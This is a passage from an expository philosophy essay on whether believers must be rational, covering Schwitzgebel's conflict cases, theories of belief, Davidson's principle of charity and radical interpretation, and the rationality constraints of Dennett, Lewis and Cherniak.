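# Must Believers Be Rational? Belief Ascription When Words, Actions and Feelings Conflict

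## What is it to believe something, and what counts as evidence of belief?

Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking something to be true. Most beliefs are mundane. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as examples that one has a head and that a coffee mug is on the desk. In everyday English "I believe" often signals faith or doubt, as Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) point out in *Belief*, but the philosophical use implies neither. A belief ascription is a statement that someone believes a given claim. People make these all day without trouble, because a person's words, actions and feelings usually point the same way. Philosophers disagree about how rational a creature has to be before anyone can rightly ascribe beliefs to it. They also disagree about what to ascribe in conflict cases, where a person's sincere words clash with their actions, emotions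 or snap judgments. Three invented conflict cases come from Eric Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010).

Juliet is a white American philosophy professor. She has read the research on race and intelligence critically, finds the case for equal intelligence compelling, and has argued for it many times, sincerely and vehemently. Her other political views are consistent with this. Yet when she looks over her class on the first day of term, some students strike her as brighter than others, and the black students never do. A perceptive comment from a black student surprises her more than the same comment from a white or Asian student, although her black students make such comments just as often. The bias affects how she grades and steers discussion. On a hiring committee, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent, and she expects less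 wit from a black cashier. Juliet may know all this about herself and dislike it. She sometimes deliberately interprets black students' remarks generously, and sometimes ends up being condescending as a result.

In Schwitzgebel's example, the Stoics have persuaded Kaipeng, who judges that death is not bad. He has reached this judgment many times and can recite the arguments for it, accepting them as he does. Yet he trembles on the battlefield, regrets the death of a good person, and takes steps to postpone his own. Schwitzgebel specifies that Kaipeng does not tremble only at the prospect of pain, that his regret is not wholly for the bereaved, and that his precautions do not come wholly from a sense of duty.

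Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, and he immediately realizes that he will have to take another route. The next day he drives towards the bridge anyway and remembers the closure only when he sees it. He does the same thing the day after, though at thirty he is too young for age to explain his forgetting. He also forgets to allow extra time for the journey, and he talks his spouse into collecting the dry cleaning, overlooking that his new route goes right past the shop.

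We would naturally say that Ben knows the bridge is closed. Most philosophers treat knowledge as a kind of belief, which would mean that he also believes it. Schwitzgebel agrees that Ben knows but denies that it follows that he believes. He holds that knowing is a capacity, that believing is a tendency, and that a person can have the capacity without the tendency.

Belief is a propositional attitude, meaning a mental state directed at a claim that can be true or false. A report of such a state names a person, an attitude and a claim, as in "Kaipeng judges that death is not bad" or "Ben's wife hopes that the bridge will reopen." Hoping, fearing, doubting and wanting are also propositional attitudes, and two people can take different attitudes to the same claim. Beliefs also last. Juliet keeps her views about race while she sleeps or mows the lawn, so her moments of sincere judgment, however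 wholehearted, are distinct from her standing attitude. Much of the dispute about her case is over whether such moments are enough to give her the standing attitude.

### Evidence of a belief and the belief itself

We can ask what would give an observer good reason to think Juliet believes the races are equal in intelligence. We can also ask what would make it true that she believes this. These questions are easy to confuse, but a medical example shows the difference. A high thermometer reading is only evidence of a fever, whereas a high body temperature is what a fever is. Philosophers would call the temperature constitutive of the fever, meaning that it is part of what makes it a fever.

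It is hard to separate what belief is from what is only evidence of it. People say what they believe and act on what they believe, and Marley-Payne observes in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* (2015) that these are excellent rules of thumb. But the definition of belief cannot include both as rules without exceptions. Juliet sincerely asserts equality and acts otherwise, which would be impossible if sincere assertion always came with belief and belief always showed itself in action.

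Some philosophers deny that conduct is merely evidence of what is in a person's mind. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) attacked the view that mental events are hidden and that observers must guess at them from bodily movements. Intelligent performances, he wrote, "are not clues to the workings of minds; they are those workings." In Ryle's view, James Boswell described Samuel Johnson's mind by describing how Johnson wrote, talked, ate and fidgeted. Ryle acknowledged that the description was incomplete, since Johnson kept some thoughts to himself.

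If what Juliet says and what she does are both just signs of some further state, then at least one of them is misleading, and a better investigator could find out which. But if her words and conduct are both part of what makes up the belief, the conflict is in the belief itself, and no investigator could resolve it.

Observers rely mainly on three kinds of evidence. One is the avowal, a sincere statement of one's own belief made aloud or in thought. Its advantage is precision, since an onlooker could not tell from anything Kaipeng does on the battlefield which Stoic argument persuaded him. But people lie, and a sincere speaker may be a poor judge of their own overall outlook.

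A person's actions can be evidence of what they believe even when they say nothing, but only together with assumptions about what else they believe and want. Someone who believes it will rain will take an umbrella if they also believe umbrellas keep rain off and want to stay dry, but not if they like getting wet. The observer also has to assume that the person does roughly what makes sense given those beliefs and wants. So we presume some rationality even in the most ordinary interpretation of behaviour, whatever we later decide about the status of that presumption.

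Emotion is harder to produce at will. Surprise is especially informative because it shows what a person expected, and Juliet's surprise at a good essay is some of the strongest evidence against her avowal. Fear is more ambiguous, which is why Schwitzgebel had to specify that pain was not the only thing that made Kaipeng tremble. Juliet's opinion that a particular applicant is not very bright is also a judgment, so the evidence doesn't divide neatly into thoughtful words and thoughtless reactions.

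Rose, Machery and colleagues, in *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief* (2017), tested how people who are not philosophers weigh words against conduct. They gave 5,788 people in 22 countries a story about Don, who tells everyone after a brain injury that an impostor has replaced his wife. In one version he refuses to eat with her or share her bed; in the other he lives with her exactly as before. Asked whether Don believes that his wife is an impostor, 91% said yes when his conduct fitted his words, and 80% said yes when it did not. Rose and colleagues conclude that people consult sincere assertion first and turn to behaviour only when there is no assertion. That goes a little beyond the figures, since fewer people ascribed the belief when Don's conduct conflicted with his words. Participants also had to choose between "believes" and "does not believe", with no middle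 option, and the story concerned a delusion, which may not be a good guide to cases like Juliet's. Still, anyone who says that the everyday concept of belief requires matching behaviour has to explain why most participants ascribed the belief without it.

### Four accounts of what belief is

Ryle's example of a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin is useful for comparing the main theories. In the passage Schwitzgebel quotes, Ryle lists what this belief involves. The skater tells himself and others that the ice is thin, objects when someone denies it and draws conclusions from it, but he also skates warily, shudders, pictures disasters and warns other people. All four theories can accept this list, but they differ over how the items on it relate to the belief.

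Representationalists hold that the skater believes the ice is thin because his mind contains a representation of the ice as thin that is ready for use in reasoning and planning. The readiness matters because a skater who merely imagines thin ice also has such a representation. Jerry Fodor took the representation to be a sentence in an inner "language of thought"; other philosophers think it is more like a map. Philosophers sometimes say that the sentence is in the skater's "belief box", a metaphor for its role in reasoning and planning rather than a place in the brain. On this view, the belief causes the skater's wary skating, which is therefore evidence of the belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of this picture. However, a person who believes there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than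 nine, fewer than ten, and so on, and nobody thinks the mind stores a separate representation for each. Representationalists usually reply that people believe such things implicitly, because they can quickly derive them from what they do store.

Functionalism defines a mental state by its typical causes and effects. Similarly, a device is a hard drive because of what it does when connected to a computer, whether it is plastic or steel, magnetic or optical. The skater's state counts as a belief that the ice is thin because it plays the right role. Seeing cracks or reading a notice typically produces it. Together with a wish to stay dry, it leads him back to the bank. It also combines with his other beliefs to produce new ones, so if he believes that thin ice means no race, he concludes that there will be no race. Mandelbaum and Ballarini call these the input, output and internal conditions.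 A functionalist can also be a representationalist, as Fodor was, by holding that only an inner representation can fill this role.

Dispositionalists hold that to believe the ice is thin is to be disposed to do, think and feel the sorts of things on Ryle's list, whatever mechanism produces those dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Most people would say, without knowing what is in his head, that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points. Older versions of the theory mentioned only outward behaviour, so they had trouble accounting for the belief of someone who hides an unpopular opinion for years. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) therefore added dispositions to feel and to reason, so that silent disapproval counts as well.

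Another skater may believe that the ice is thin but warn nobody because he would enjoy watching the others fall in. His silence does not count against his having the belief, because his malice explains it. Schwitzgebel calls such factors excusing conditions. He insists that they must have limits, since otherwise a defender could save any ascription of belief by excusing all the behaviour that did not fit it, but he gives only a rough rule for where the limits fall. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that his amendments fail to revive the theory.

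According to interpretationism, the skater believes that the ice is thin if the best way for an observer to make sense of his behaviour and predict what he will do next includes ascribing that belief to him, along with suitable desires. No one has to be watching, as long as the interpretation would work. Daniel Dennett called this method taking the "intentional stance", which means treating a system as a rational agent and predicting that it will do what makes sense given its beliefs and desires. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a stranger with an unknown language and has to work out the stranger's meanings and beliefs together. Both methods presuppose that the subject is largely rational, so interpretationism is the account that most obviously risks making rationality a condition of having beliefs at all. Davidson argued that rationality is such a condition.

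A representationalist asks which representations Juliet has stored and which of them guides her reasoning. A functionalist asks how much of the causal role of belief one of her states fills. A dispositionalist looks at her tendencies. An interpretationist tests which of the rival ascriptions better predicts her behaviour, and may find that the answer depends on whether she is in a debate or marking essays. None of the four approaches guarantees a clear answer, because roles, patterns and profiles can all be met only in part.

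### Not knowing, half-believing and there being no fact

"It's unclear whether Juliet believes it" can mean three different things. It may mean only that the speaker doesn't know. For example, a colleague who has heard Juliet argue but never seen her teach lacks evidence that sitting in on her classes would provide.

It may mean that she is unsure. Philosophers measure confidence by credence, a number from 0 (certain that a claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true), and often use bets to determine it. Someone who will pay at most 75 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the restaurant is open, and nothing if it is closed, has a credence of 0.75 that it is open. A middling credence is a definite state, but these characters are not in it. If Ben thought the bridge was as likely to be closed as open, he would check the traffic news or leave early. Instead, he plans with complete confidence when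 he reads the email and drives towards the bridge with complete confidence. Juliet does not hedge in debate either. Averaging her confident statements with her biased reactions to get 0.5 would describe a hesitant person quite unlike her, which is one reason Schwitzgebel thinks that a single number often fails in such cases.

Or it may mean that the matter is indeterminate, so that there is no fact to be unclear about. Even if the colleague learned all of Juliet's reactions, her private thoughts and the workings of her brain, this might not settle whether she believes that the races are equally intelligent, just as knowing that a man is exactly five foot eleven need not settle whether he is tall. Dennett and Davidson argued for indeterminacy on grounds other than the vagueness of words like "tall". They held that two incompatible interpretations of a person can sometimes fit equally well,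 and that nothing then makes either one correct. When Schwitzgebel says that Juliet is in between believing and not believing, he means that the matter is indeterminate, not that he doesn't know the answer.

Two questions therefore remain open. The first is whether the nature of belief requires a creature to be largely rational to have any beliefs. The second is what, if anything, settles what a person believes when their words, actions and feelings conflict. An answer to either question limits the answers to the other, because Juliet, Kaipeng and Ben all fall short of rationality in some way, and a theory that requires believers to be too coherent may leave nothing to say about what they believe.

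## Why did Davidson hold that only a largely rational creature can have beliefs?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) came to the subject of belief by asking what it would take for one person to understand another's speech. He concluded that the listener has to find the speaker largely rational, and that this is so because of what beliefs are, whoever is listening. Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, calls such a view "normativism". Someone who concluded only from studying many people that most of them reason fairly well would not be a normativist, because further study could change that conclusion.

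### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

Davidson called his thought experiment about the interpreter and the stranger "radical interpretation" and adapted it from an idea of his teacher, W. V. O. Quine. The interpreter has no dictionary or bilingual guide, and knows nothing in particular about what the stranger believes or wants. Her only evidence about his mind is which sentences he holds true, and in what circumstances. This evidence is limited because we can often see that someone accepts a sentence in a foreign language without having any idea what it means.

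In Quine's example, a rabbit runs past and the man says "Gavagai". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes the interpreter's next three steps. First, she records that he held "Gavagai" true on Saturday at noon, when he could see a rabbit. After collecting many such records from him and his neighbours, she generalizes that speakers of this language hold "Gavagai" true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit. Finally, she infers that a speaker's utterance of "Gavagai" is true if and only if that speaker can see a rabbit at the time.

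The final step takes her from what people accept to what is true, and her records alone do not justify it. Suppose the man accepts "Gavagai" on twenty occasions, each time with a rabbit in front of him. Perhaps the sentence means that there is a rabbit, and he believes there is one. But it might mean that there is a cat, and he takes every rabbit for a cat. Or it might mean that there are no rabbits about, and he is wrong every time. All three explanations predict the same twenty acceptances. What he accepts depends on both what his words mean and what he believes, and she knows neither. Davidson called the attitude of holding a sentence true a "vector of two forces".

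She can work out what his words mean only by holding his beliefs fixed. The principle of charity lets her do this by assuming that he believes what she would believe in his place. Ten yards from a rabbit in good light, she would believe that there was a rabbit. If he does too, she can rule out the cat and the missing rabbits, and she has a meaning for "Gavagai".

She can drop the assumption in particular cases. Suppose that on the twenty-first occasion, at dusk, the man says "Gavagai" while looking at a brown stone. It is simpler for her to conclude that he mistook the stone for a rabbit, as she might have done herself, than that the word also covers stones at dusk. So she credits him with a false belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, she keeps adjusting meanings and beliefs to fit each other until the whole account is stable. Davidson thought that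 we need the notion of belief mainly for cases like the one with the stone. "Error is what gives belief its point," he wrote (quoted in Ellis, *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*). If the man were never wrong, she could explain what he says from what his words mean and where the rabbits are alone.

Nobody has to learn a language this way. In *Problems of Rationality*, a posthumous collection of his essays, Davidson (2004) admits that real interpreters never have enough of this thin evidence and always have plenty of other kinds. He wanted to know which features of thought and speech make it possible to interpret them at all.

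### The two parts of charity

Davidson later split charity into a principle of coherence and a principle of correspondence. Coherence has the interpreter assume that the man's beliefs are largely consistent, and that he reasons and acts sensibly given them. Correspondence has her assume that his beliefs about his surroundings are largely true and are about the things that cause them. The rabbit example relied on correspondence. Coherence helps her interpret words that don't stand for anything she could point at. For example, if he never accepts a sentence together with the same sentence prefixed by "mu", then "mu" probably means "not". If he accepted sentences with and without "mu" in no consistent pattern, she could not work out what "mu" meant, or whether it meant anything.

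Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, argues that the two principles have different grounds. Coherence rests on what it takes to be an agent. People speak for reasons, and to have a reason is to have beliefs and desires that fit together and make the action look sensible. A creature whose attitudes did not fit together at all would have no reasons, and so could not speak.

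Correspondence does not follow from that. Descartes imagined an evil demon who feeds a thinker false appearances, and the victim could reason flawlessly while being wrong about nearly everything around him. To get correspondence, Davidson appealed to the public nature of language. People can learn what others mean only from evidence open to everyone, he argued, so any speaker must be someone an interpreter could understand from such evidence. As the rabbit example shows, the interpreter could do that only if the speaker's beliefs about what was in front of him were mostly true.

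Ludwig adds that Davidson stated correspondence in three ways that are not equivalent. Sometimes he wrote that speakers largely agree with their interpreter, sometimes that the sentences they hold true are mostly true, and sometimes that their beliefs about their surroundings are mostly true. Ludwig prefers the version about beliefs because only it gets the interpreter out of the circle. If a speaker is mostly right about his surroundings, a belief that rabbits regularly prompt in him is very probably about rabbits.

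### One belief needs many others

Another of Davidson's arguments starts from beliefs themselves. In Ludwig's illustration, a woman believes that there is a gun in the desk drawer. We would not say this of her unless we also took her to believe that guns are artefacts and fire bullets, that drawers open and have space inside them, that the desk is bigger than the drawer, and much else. If she believed none of these things, "gun" and "drawer" would be the wrong words for whatever she had in mind. A belief has its content only as part of a network of beliefs, which philosophers call the holism of belief.

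Davidson's example is the belief that it is about to rain, which is connected with taking an umbrella and with other beliefs. Someone who believes that it is about to rain and that whenever it rains it pours, will expect it to pour. Davidson argued that without any such connections, nothing would make it a belief about rain. He therefore held that the connections are constitutive of the belief.

Holism does not by itself prove that believers are largely rational. As Ludwig concedes, a creature could have enough related beliefs to be thinking about guns and still hold many inconsistent beliefs, reason badly, and usually act on the weaker reason. He therefore asks us to imagine someone becoming gradually more incoherent. Suppose the woman says that the gun is in the drawer, wants it, and goes to look in the kitchen. She may just be distracted; Ben did much the same when he drove to the closed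 bridge. Next she says that the drawer is also empty, and sees no conflict. Then she says that guns are dangerous, which is why children should play with them. Eventually nothing she says follows from anything else she says, and nothing she does helps her get anything she seems to want. At first we could ascribe to her a belief and a lapse of attention, but now we have no reason to say that she believes the gun is in the drawer rather than that it isn't, or that she is thinking about guns at all.

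Ludwig concludes that we can treat something as an agent only if we find it largely coherent, and that we can recognize particular irrationalities only in an agent that mostly makes sense. Davidson similarly wrote that the more flamboyant the irrationality we ascribe to someone, "the less clear it is how to describe any of his attitudes".

The argument is persuasive about the two ends of the series. It does not settle where agency ends, and Ludwig allows that "agent" is a vague word with no precise cut-off. It also relies on what we would be willing to say about the woman. We might be unable to tell what she believes because she no longer has beliefs, or because we are not clever enough to follow her.

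### Reading credences off choices

Davidson modelled his interpreter's procedure on a mathematical method that the British philosopher Frank Ramsey devised in the 1920s for a very similar problem. If a person turns down a bet on rain, she may think rain unlikely or she may not want the prize, and an observer who sees only her choice cannot tell which. Ramsey found a way to identify a claim that she thinks equally likely to be true or false, without knowing how strong her desires are.

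Suppose that Anna prefers a week in Rome to a week at home. We offer her a choice between two gambles on a coin. With one gamble she gets Rome if the coin lands heads and stays at home if it lands tails. With the other she stays at home on heads and gets Rome on tails. She is indifferent. Let *a* be the value she puts on Rome, *b* the value she puts on home, and *c* her credence in heads. If she values a gamble by weighting each outcome by its probability, her indifference means that

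*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b* = *cb* + (1 − *c*)*a*, and therefore (2*c* − 1)(*a* − *b*) = 0.

Since she prefers Rome, *a* − *b* is not zero. So 2*c* − 1 must be, and her credence in heads is one half. (The coin must not matter to her for its own sake. If she thought heads a good omen, the calculation would fail.)

We can now use the coin to measure how much she values other outcomes. We assign Rome 100 and home 0, though these numbers are as arbitrary as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. A coin toss between the two is then worth 50 to her. If she would just as soon have a week in Wales for certain, Wales is worth 50. A coin toss between Rome and Wales is worth 75, and if she likes a week in Paris exactly as much, Paris is worth 75 too. These values then let us find her credence in anything. We might offer her Rome if it rains on Friday and home if it doesn't. If she is indifferent between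 that and Paris for certain, her credence in rain times 100 equals 75, so she thinks rain is 75% likely.

None of this works if Anna's preferences run in a circle. Suppose she prefers Rome to Wales, Wales to home, and home to Rome. Rome would then need a higher value than Wales, Wales a higher value than home, and home a higher value than Rome, and no numbers can meet all three conditions. Ludwig points out that such a person would also be easy to exploit, since she would pay a penny for each swap to something she preferred and could go round the circle for ever.

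Anna's bets can also be inconsistent. Suppose she pays 75 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 75 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. She has spent $1.50 and will get back $1. The first purchase implies that her credence in rain is 0.75, and the second implies that it is 0.25. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Sumpter (2026) explains in *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* that, in the tradition Ramsey began, a person's credences are coherent if they do not lead her to accept a Dutch book. Coherence does not guarantee truth, since Anna could price every ticket consistently and still be certain that the moon is made of cheese. Sumpter, following Davidson, therefore wants more from a rational set of beliefs than coherence.

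For Davidson, Ramsey's method had a practical flaw. The experimenter describes the gambles to Anna in words, so he already has to know what she takes the words to mean, and a radical interpreter does not know that. Davidson therefore used a version of the theory by the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which does without gambles. The interpreter needs to know only which of two sentences a stranger would rather have true. Give the value 0 to a sentence that is true whatever happens, such as "It will rain or it won't". The value of rain and the value of no rain, each weighted by its probability, must then average out at 0. If *s* is "It will rain", prob(*s*) the stranger's credence in it, and des(*s*) how desirable he finds its being true, it follows that

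prob(*s*) = 1 / (1 − des(*s*)/des(not-*s*)).

A farmer who rates rain at +2 and no rain at −6 has a credence in rain of 1/(1 + 1/3), or 0.75. If he instead rated no rain at +6, he would be pleased to learn that it will rain and pleased to learn that it won't, although he already knows that one or the other must happen. The formula would then give 1.5, which cannot be a credence because credences don't exceed 1.

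The interpreter can work out which word means "not" from the stranger's preferences among sentences. Davidson proved that when those preferences form a certain pattern, a word that joins the sentences can only mean "not both", and logicians can define "not", "and" and "or" from "not both". Once she has identified those words, she can calculate the stranger's credences in sentences she still doesn't understand. Then she looks for what changes them. If his credence in one sentence is high whenever the coffee is ready and low whenever it isn't, she tries out the reading "The coffee is ready".

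So an interpreter could, in principle, recover a coherent chooser's credences, desires and meanings from his preferences. This does not show that an incoherent chooser has none, just as a kitchen scale's failure to weigh an elephant does not show that the elephant has no weight. Davidson would have rejected the comparison, because he thought that belief requires coherence in the way that length requires a certain rule: if a pole is longer than a rake, and the rake is longer than a broom, then the pole is longer than the broom. If objects broke that rule, it would make no sense to speak of their lengths, even as something we had failed to measure.

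Davidson's discussion of circular preferences suggests that belief and desire tolerate more inconsistency than length does. He imagines someone choosing between a large house at $1,000 a month, a medium one at $800 and a small one at $600. She prefers the large to the medium and the medium to the small, because each time the extra cost is modest, but she prefers the small to the large because that difference is too much. Davidson tells her that this is irrational. She replies that she would take the large house if all three were on offer, and prefers the small one only when the choice is between those two. Davidson admits that he would have trouble explaining what is wrong with this, and that a Dutch book argument against her would need questionable assumptions. He decides that he was mistaken to try to argue her into the principles of decision theory, because everyone who has preferences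 already subscribes to them, even if people sometimes go against them. "Rationality, in this primitive sense, is a condition of having thoughts at all," he writes. But we understand her, and although her circular preferences would defeat Ramsey's method, nobody would conclude that she has no beliefs about houses.

### How rational is "largely rational"?

Davidson called rationality a "constitutive ideal", a standard that governs which attitudes we can ascribe to anyone, because meeting it to some degree is part of having attitudes. He was less clear about what degree is required. In 1970 he wrote that an interpreter should look for a theory on which the other person is "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good" by the interpreter's own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* treats this as a strong reading of charity, on which the interpreter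 should maximize agreement with the other person. Elsewhere Davidson wrote that we make most sense of people when we interpret them to optimize agreement. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) quotes this remark in adapting charity to the formal analysis of arguments.

The strong reading is a bad rule for interpreters, as an incident from Davidson's life shows. Coming home from work at Princeton, he walked into the wrong house in a row of attached ones and sat down. When his neighbour's wife offered him a drink, he thought it very kind of her to do this in his house, and supposed that his wife had rearranged the furniture. An interpreter who wanted as much agreement as possible would credit him with the true belief that he was next door, and then could not explain his behaviour. She does better to credit him with the false belief that he was at home, which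 anyone might have formed in a room of the same size and shape as their own.

Richard Grandy proposed a rule of this kind in 1973 under the name "principle of humanity". The interpreter puts herself in the other person's position, makes allowance for his evidence and powers of reasoning, and tries to avoid ascribing errors that she cannot explain. She can still ascribe errors that she can explain. For example, someone who has only ever watched the sky may well think that the sun goes round the earth, and an interpreter who insisted on agreeing with him would make his astronomy unintelligible. Alvin Goldman drops the idea of a rule and suggests that we interpret people by simulating them, imagining what we would think in their situation. Davidson's mature practice was closer to Grandy's principle than his slogans about maximizing agreement suggest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls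 such talk misleading, because Davidson's interpreter ascribes false beliefs whenever what she knows about the speaker makes them more reasonable.

Even under the weak reading, no believer could be irrational most of the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can recognize an error as explicable only if most of what surrounds it makes sense. Davidson's mistake about the house is explicable because he recognized his neighbour, knew what a drink was and expected furniture to stay put unless someone moved it.

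Jackman, in *Belief, Rationality, and Psychophysical Laws*, argues that Davidson never settled how demanding his ideal of rationality was. Jackman imagines a "cerebroscope", a device that reads brain states in full detail. Suppose everyone in whom it has detected a certain state has believed that rhubarb is nourishing. Then it detects that state in someone whose other beliefs have a remote consequence that contradicts this. If the ideal includes perfect consistency and drawing every consequence of one's beliefs, we must refuse to ascribe the rhubarb belief to this person. That would be absurd, because real people are inconsistent in such ways all the time, and probably no human brain could avoid it. If the ideal includes only the inferences that every mind makes, people do satisfy it, but it looks quite modest. Brian Loar drew up fifteen logical rules of this sort. One is that someone who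 believes that neither of two claims is true does not believe either of them. Loar, a functionalist, thought a brain could satisfy such rules simply by having the right causal organization.

Jackman argues against Davidson's further claim that no strict laws connect beliefs with brain states. To support that claim, Davidson needed an ideal of rationality demanding enough to have no counterpart in physics but modest enough for people to meet. Someone defending only the rationality constraint can rely on the modest ideal, but the constraint then excludes far fewer creatures than the phrase "a believer of truths" suggests. Davidson denied that there was a short, definite list of principles that a believer has to follow.

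Gibson finds both a maximization principle and a threshold principle in Davidson's early papers. Under the maximization principle, an interpreter should, other things being equal, choose the interpretation on which the person makes more sense. The threshold principle sets a minimum of rationality for having beliefs at all. Maximizing could be excellent advice for interpreters even if that minimum were very low or did not exist.

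### From how we interpret to what believers are like

Davidson may be right about everything an interpreter has to assume and still be wrong about believers. Ellis illustrates this with the "museum theorist", who thinks that beliefs are objects passing across a private inner stage. The museum theorist can accept all of Davidson's points about method, including that an interpreter has to presume coherence and truth because she cannot see the inner objects. He denies only that this tells us what a belief is. Ellis thinks the museum picture is confused, but the example shows the gap between how we interpret believers and what beliefs are even if the picture is wrong. The fact that interpretation sometimes succeeds shows only that some believers are the way an interpreter needs them to be. Similarly, a comfortable chair has to feel good to sit in, but we can't conclude from some chairs being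 comfortable that all chairs feel good to sit in.

Davidson's argument needs the premise that, for every being with beliefs, some possible interpreter could discover those beliefs from everything the being does or would do. Combined with the claim that only largely rational creatures are interpretable, this premise entails that every believer is largely rational. Davidson accepted the premise, writing, "What we could not interpret is not thought." But Ellis finds little argument for it in his work, and other philosophers reject it. Colin McGinn holds that a person who never let experience shape his beliefs would be uninterpretable but possible. John Searle holds that conscious mental states could exist, with all their essential features, without any behaviour.

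The fact that beliefs help to explain what people do is not enough to establish Davidson's premise. It may mean that every belief would affect behaviour in some circumstances, but a belief can do that without anyone being able to infer it from the behaviour. The man who took every rabbit for a cat had a belief that affected what he said, yet nobody could have identified it from twenty observations without relying on the principle of charity.

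Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked a more basic question in their paper "Is Radical Interpretation Possible?" Davidson reports that Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky both objected that neither field linguists nor children learn languages from such thin evidence. Linguists start with a great deal of knowledge and method, and in Chomsky's view children are born with much of the grammar. If so, people's success in understanding each other is no evidence that anyone could do it from scratch.

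Davidson replied that he had never been describing linguists or children. Even if we were all born speaking English, he wrote, we would still have to ask what gives our sentences their content and how others can understand them. He also insisted that however much grammar is inborn, children have to learn what particular words mean from the people around them. His reply answers the complaint that he had the facts of language learning wrong, but it does not show that the thin evidence would ever be enough, which he needs to show.

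Ludwig raises the same doubt. He agrees that language has to be a means of communication, but holds that it is enough for speakers to understand others who have similar beliefs and can express similar things. In practice, we know a good deal about our own psychology, and we can assume that other people have the same sort of bodies and live in the same sort of world. Relying on this, we can interpret them without any guarantee that every possible speaker is mostly right about their surroundings.

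It is also not obvious why an interpreter should have to rely only on behaviour. David Lewis's version of radical interpretation starts from all the physical facts about a person, including the mechanisms inside the head, and *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that programmes like Lewis's have gradually replaced the purely behavioural ones. Lewis's interpreter would still have to decide which inner states count as beliefs about rabbits, but might be able to interpret a believer whom Davidson's interpreter could not.

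These objections weaken correspondence most, because it depends on the claim that any speaker must be open to public interpretation. Coherence also rests on the argument from holism, which concerns what makes a belief the belief it is, whether or not anyone interprets it. Fodor rejected holism too, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he did so largely to defend the possibility of a certain kind of science of the mind. If a brain state could be about guns simply because of some causal link to guns, the woman's beliefs about bullets and drawers would usually accompany her belief about the gun but would not be part of what makes it that belief.

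Davidson needs more than holism to show that believers must be largely rational. He argued that a claim owes its identity to its logical relations with other claims. For instance, a claim compatible with the claim that it is not raining could not be the claim that it is raining. But those are relations between claims, and people often believe a claim without believing what follows from it. Everyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic does so without believing most of its theorems. To reach a conclusion about believers, Davidson has to add that someone who missed the obvious connections would not have grasped the claim at all. This is very plausible if the person misses all of them, but less plausible the fewer they miss.

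## How much rationality could belief require, given how badly people reason in experiments?

A believer can miss some of the connections between claims, but presumably not all of them. Philosophers who accept the rationality constraint disagree about how many a believer can miss. Daniel Dennett's early work required perfect reasoning, David Lewis required something close to it, and Christopher Cherniak required only that a believer make some of the inferences that are plainly worth making. Psychologists have found that most people fail certain very simple reasoning problems, so too high a standard would imply that nobody has any beliefs.

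### From the ideal reasoner to the minimal one

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, began by asking how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its moves. In principle, the player could trace the electricity through its circuits (the "physical stance") or work through its program (the "design stance"), but even in 1971 the best programs were too complex for either. So the player takes the "intentional stance" and expects the computer to make the best move, given the rules, the aim of winning and the information it has. Dennett thought it made no difference whether we call this information the computer's beliefs, since the predictions are the same either way.

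We do much the same with animals. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go. But we can predict this from its beliefs only if it infers from "there is a cat to the left" and "if there is a cat to the left, I had better not go left" that it had better not go left. If it might just as well believe both and go left anyway, ascribing the beliefs would not help us predict what it will do. Dennett concluded that to treat something as having beliefs is to suppose that it also believes what follows from them, and that an ideal system would believe every truth of logic. He knew that no actual system is ideal, but he held that the more errors we have to allow for, the more cumbersome our predictions become, until we give up on beliefs and predict from the system's design instead.

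The mouse has to draw only one easy conclusion, which is a long way from drawing all of them. Lewis arrived at a lower standard by asking what the word "belief" means. He thought it works like "gluon": all that most of us can say about gluons is that they are whatever does the job that particle physics assigns to them. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels (2022), in *Delusions and Madmen*, reconstruct his argument from five premises, which in plainer words are these:

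1. A theoretical term stands for whatever plays a certain causal role, namely the one that the theory describes.
2. It is therefore true by definition that if there are such things, they play that role. Physicists had to discover that there are gluons, but not that gluons do what gluons do.
3. Everyone has an implicit theory of how beliefs and desires lead people to act, which philosophers call folk psychology.
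4. "Belief" is a theoretical term of folk psychology.
5. According to folk psychology, beliefs have causes and effects that make anyone who has them at least minimally rational.

The first four premises imply that beliefs, by definition, play the role that folk psychology gives them. Together with the fifth, they imply that every believer is, by definition, at least minimally rational.

The argument needs the fifth premise because folk psychology is a theory about causes, and causes need not be reasonable. Lewis held that the causes folk psychology describes are reasonable. We expect people to believe what they see, and to do what would get them what they want if their beliefs were true. He wrote that folk psychology "credits us with a modicum of rationality", and he explicitly denied that a believer has to be an ideal reasoner. He later allowed that a single "madman" could fall below the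 standard, provided others of his kind met it. Smithies and colleagues reject the fourth premise because they think we also understand belief from our own experience of feeling convinced.

*Minimal Rationality* (Cherniak, 1981) lowered the standard again, requiring a believer to make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that are apparently appropriate given what the believer wants. Someone who wants to protect their suede shoes, and believes that it is raining and that rain ruins suede, should at least sometimes conclude that they should wear other shoes. They need not conclude that either it is raining or Napoleon was Dutch, although that also follows from what they believe.

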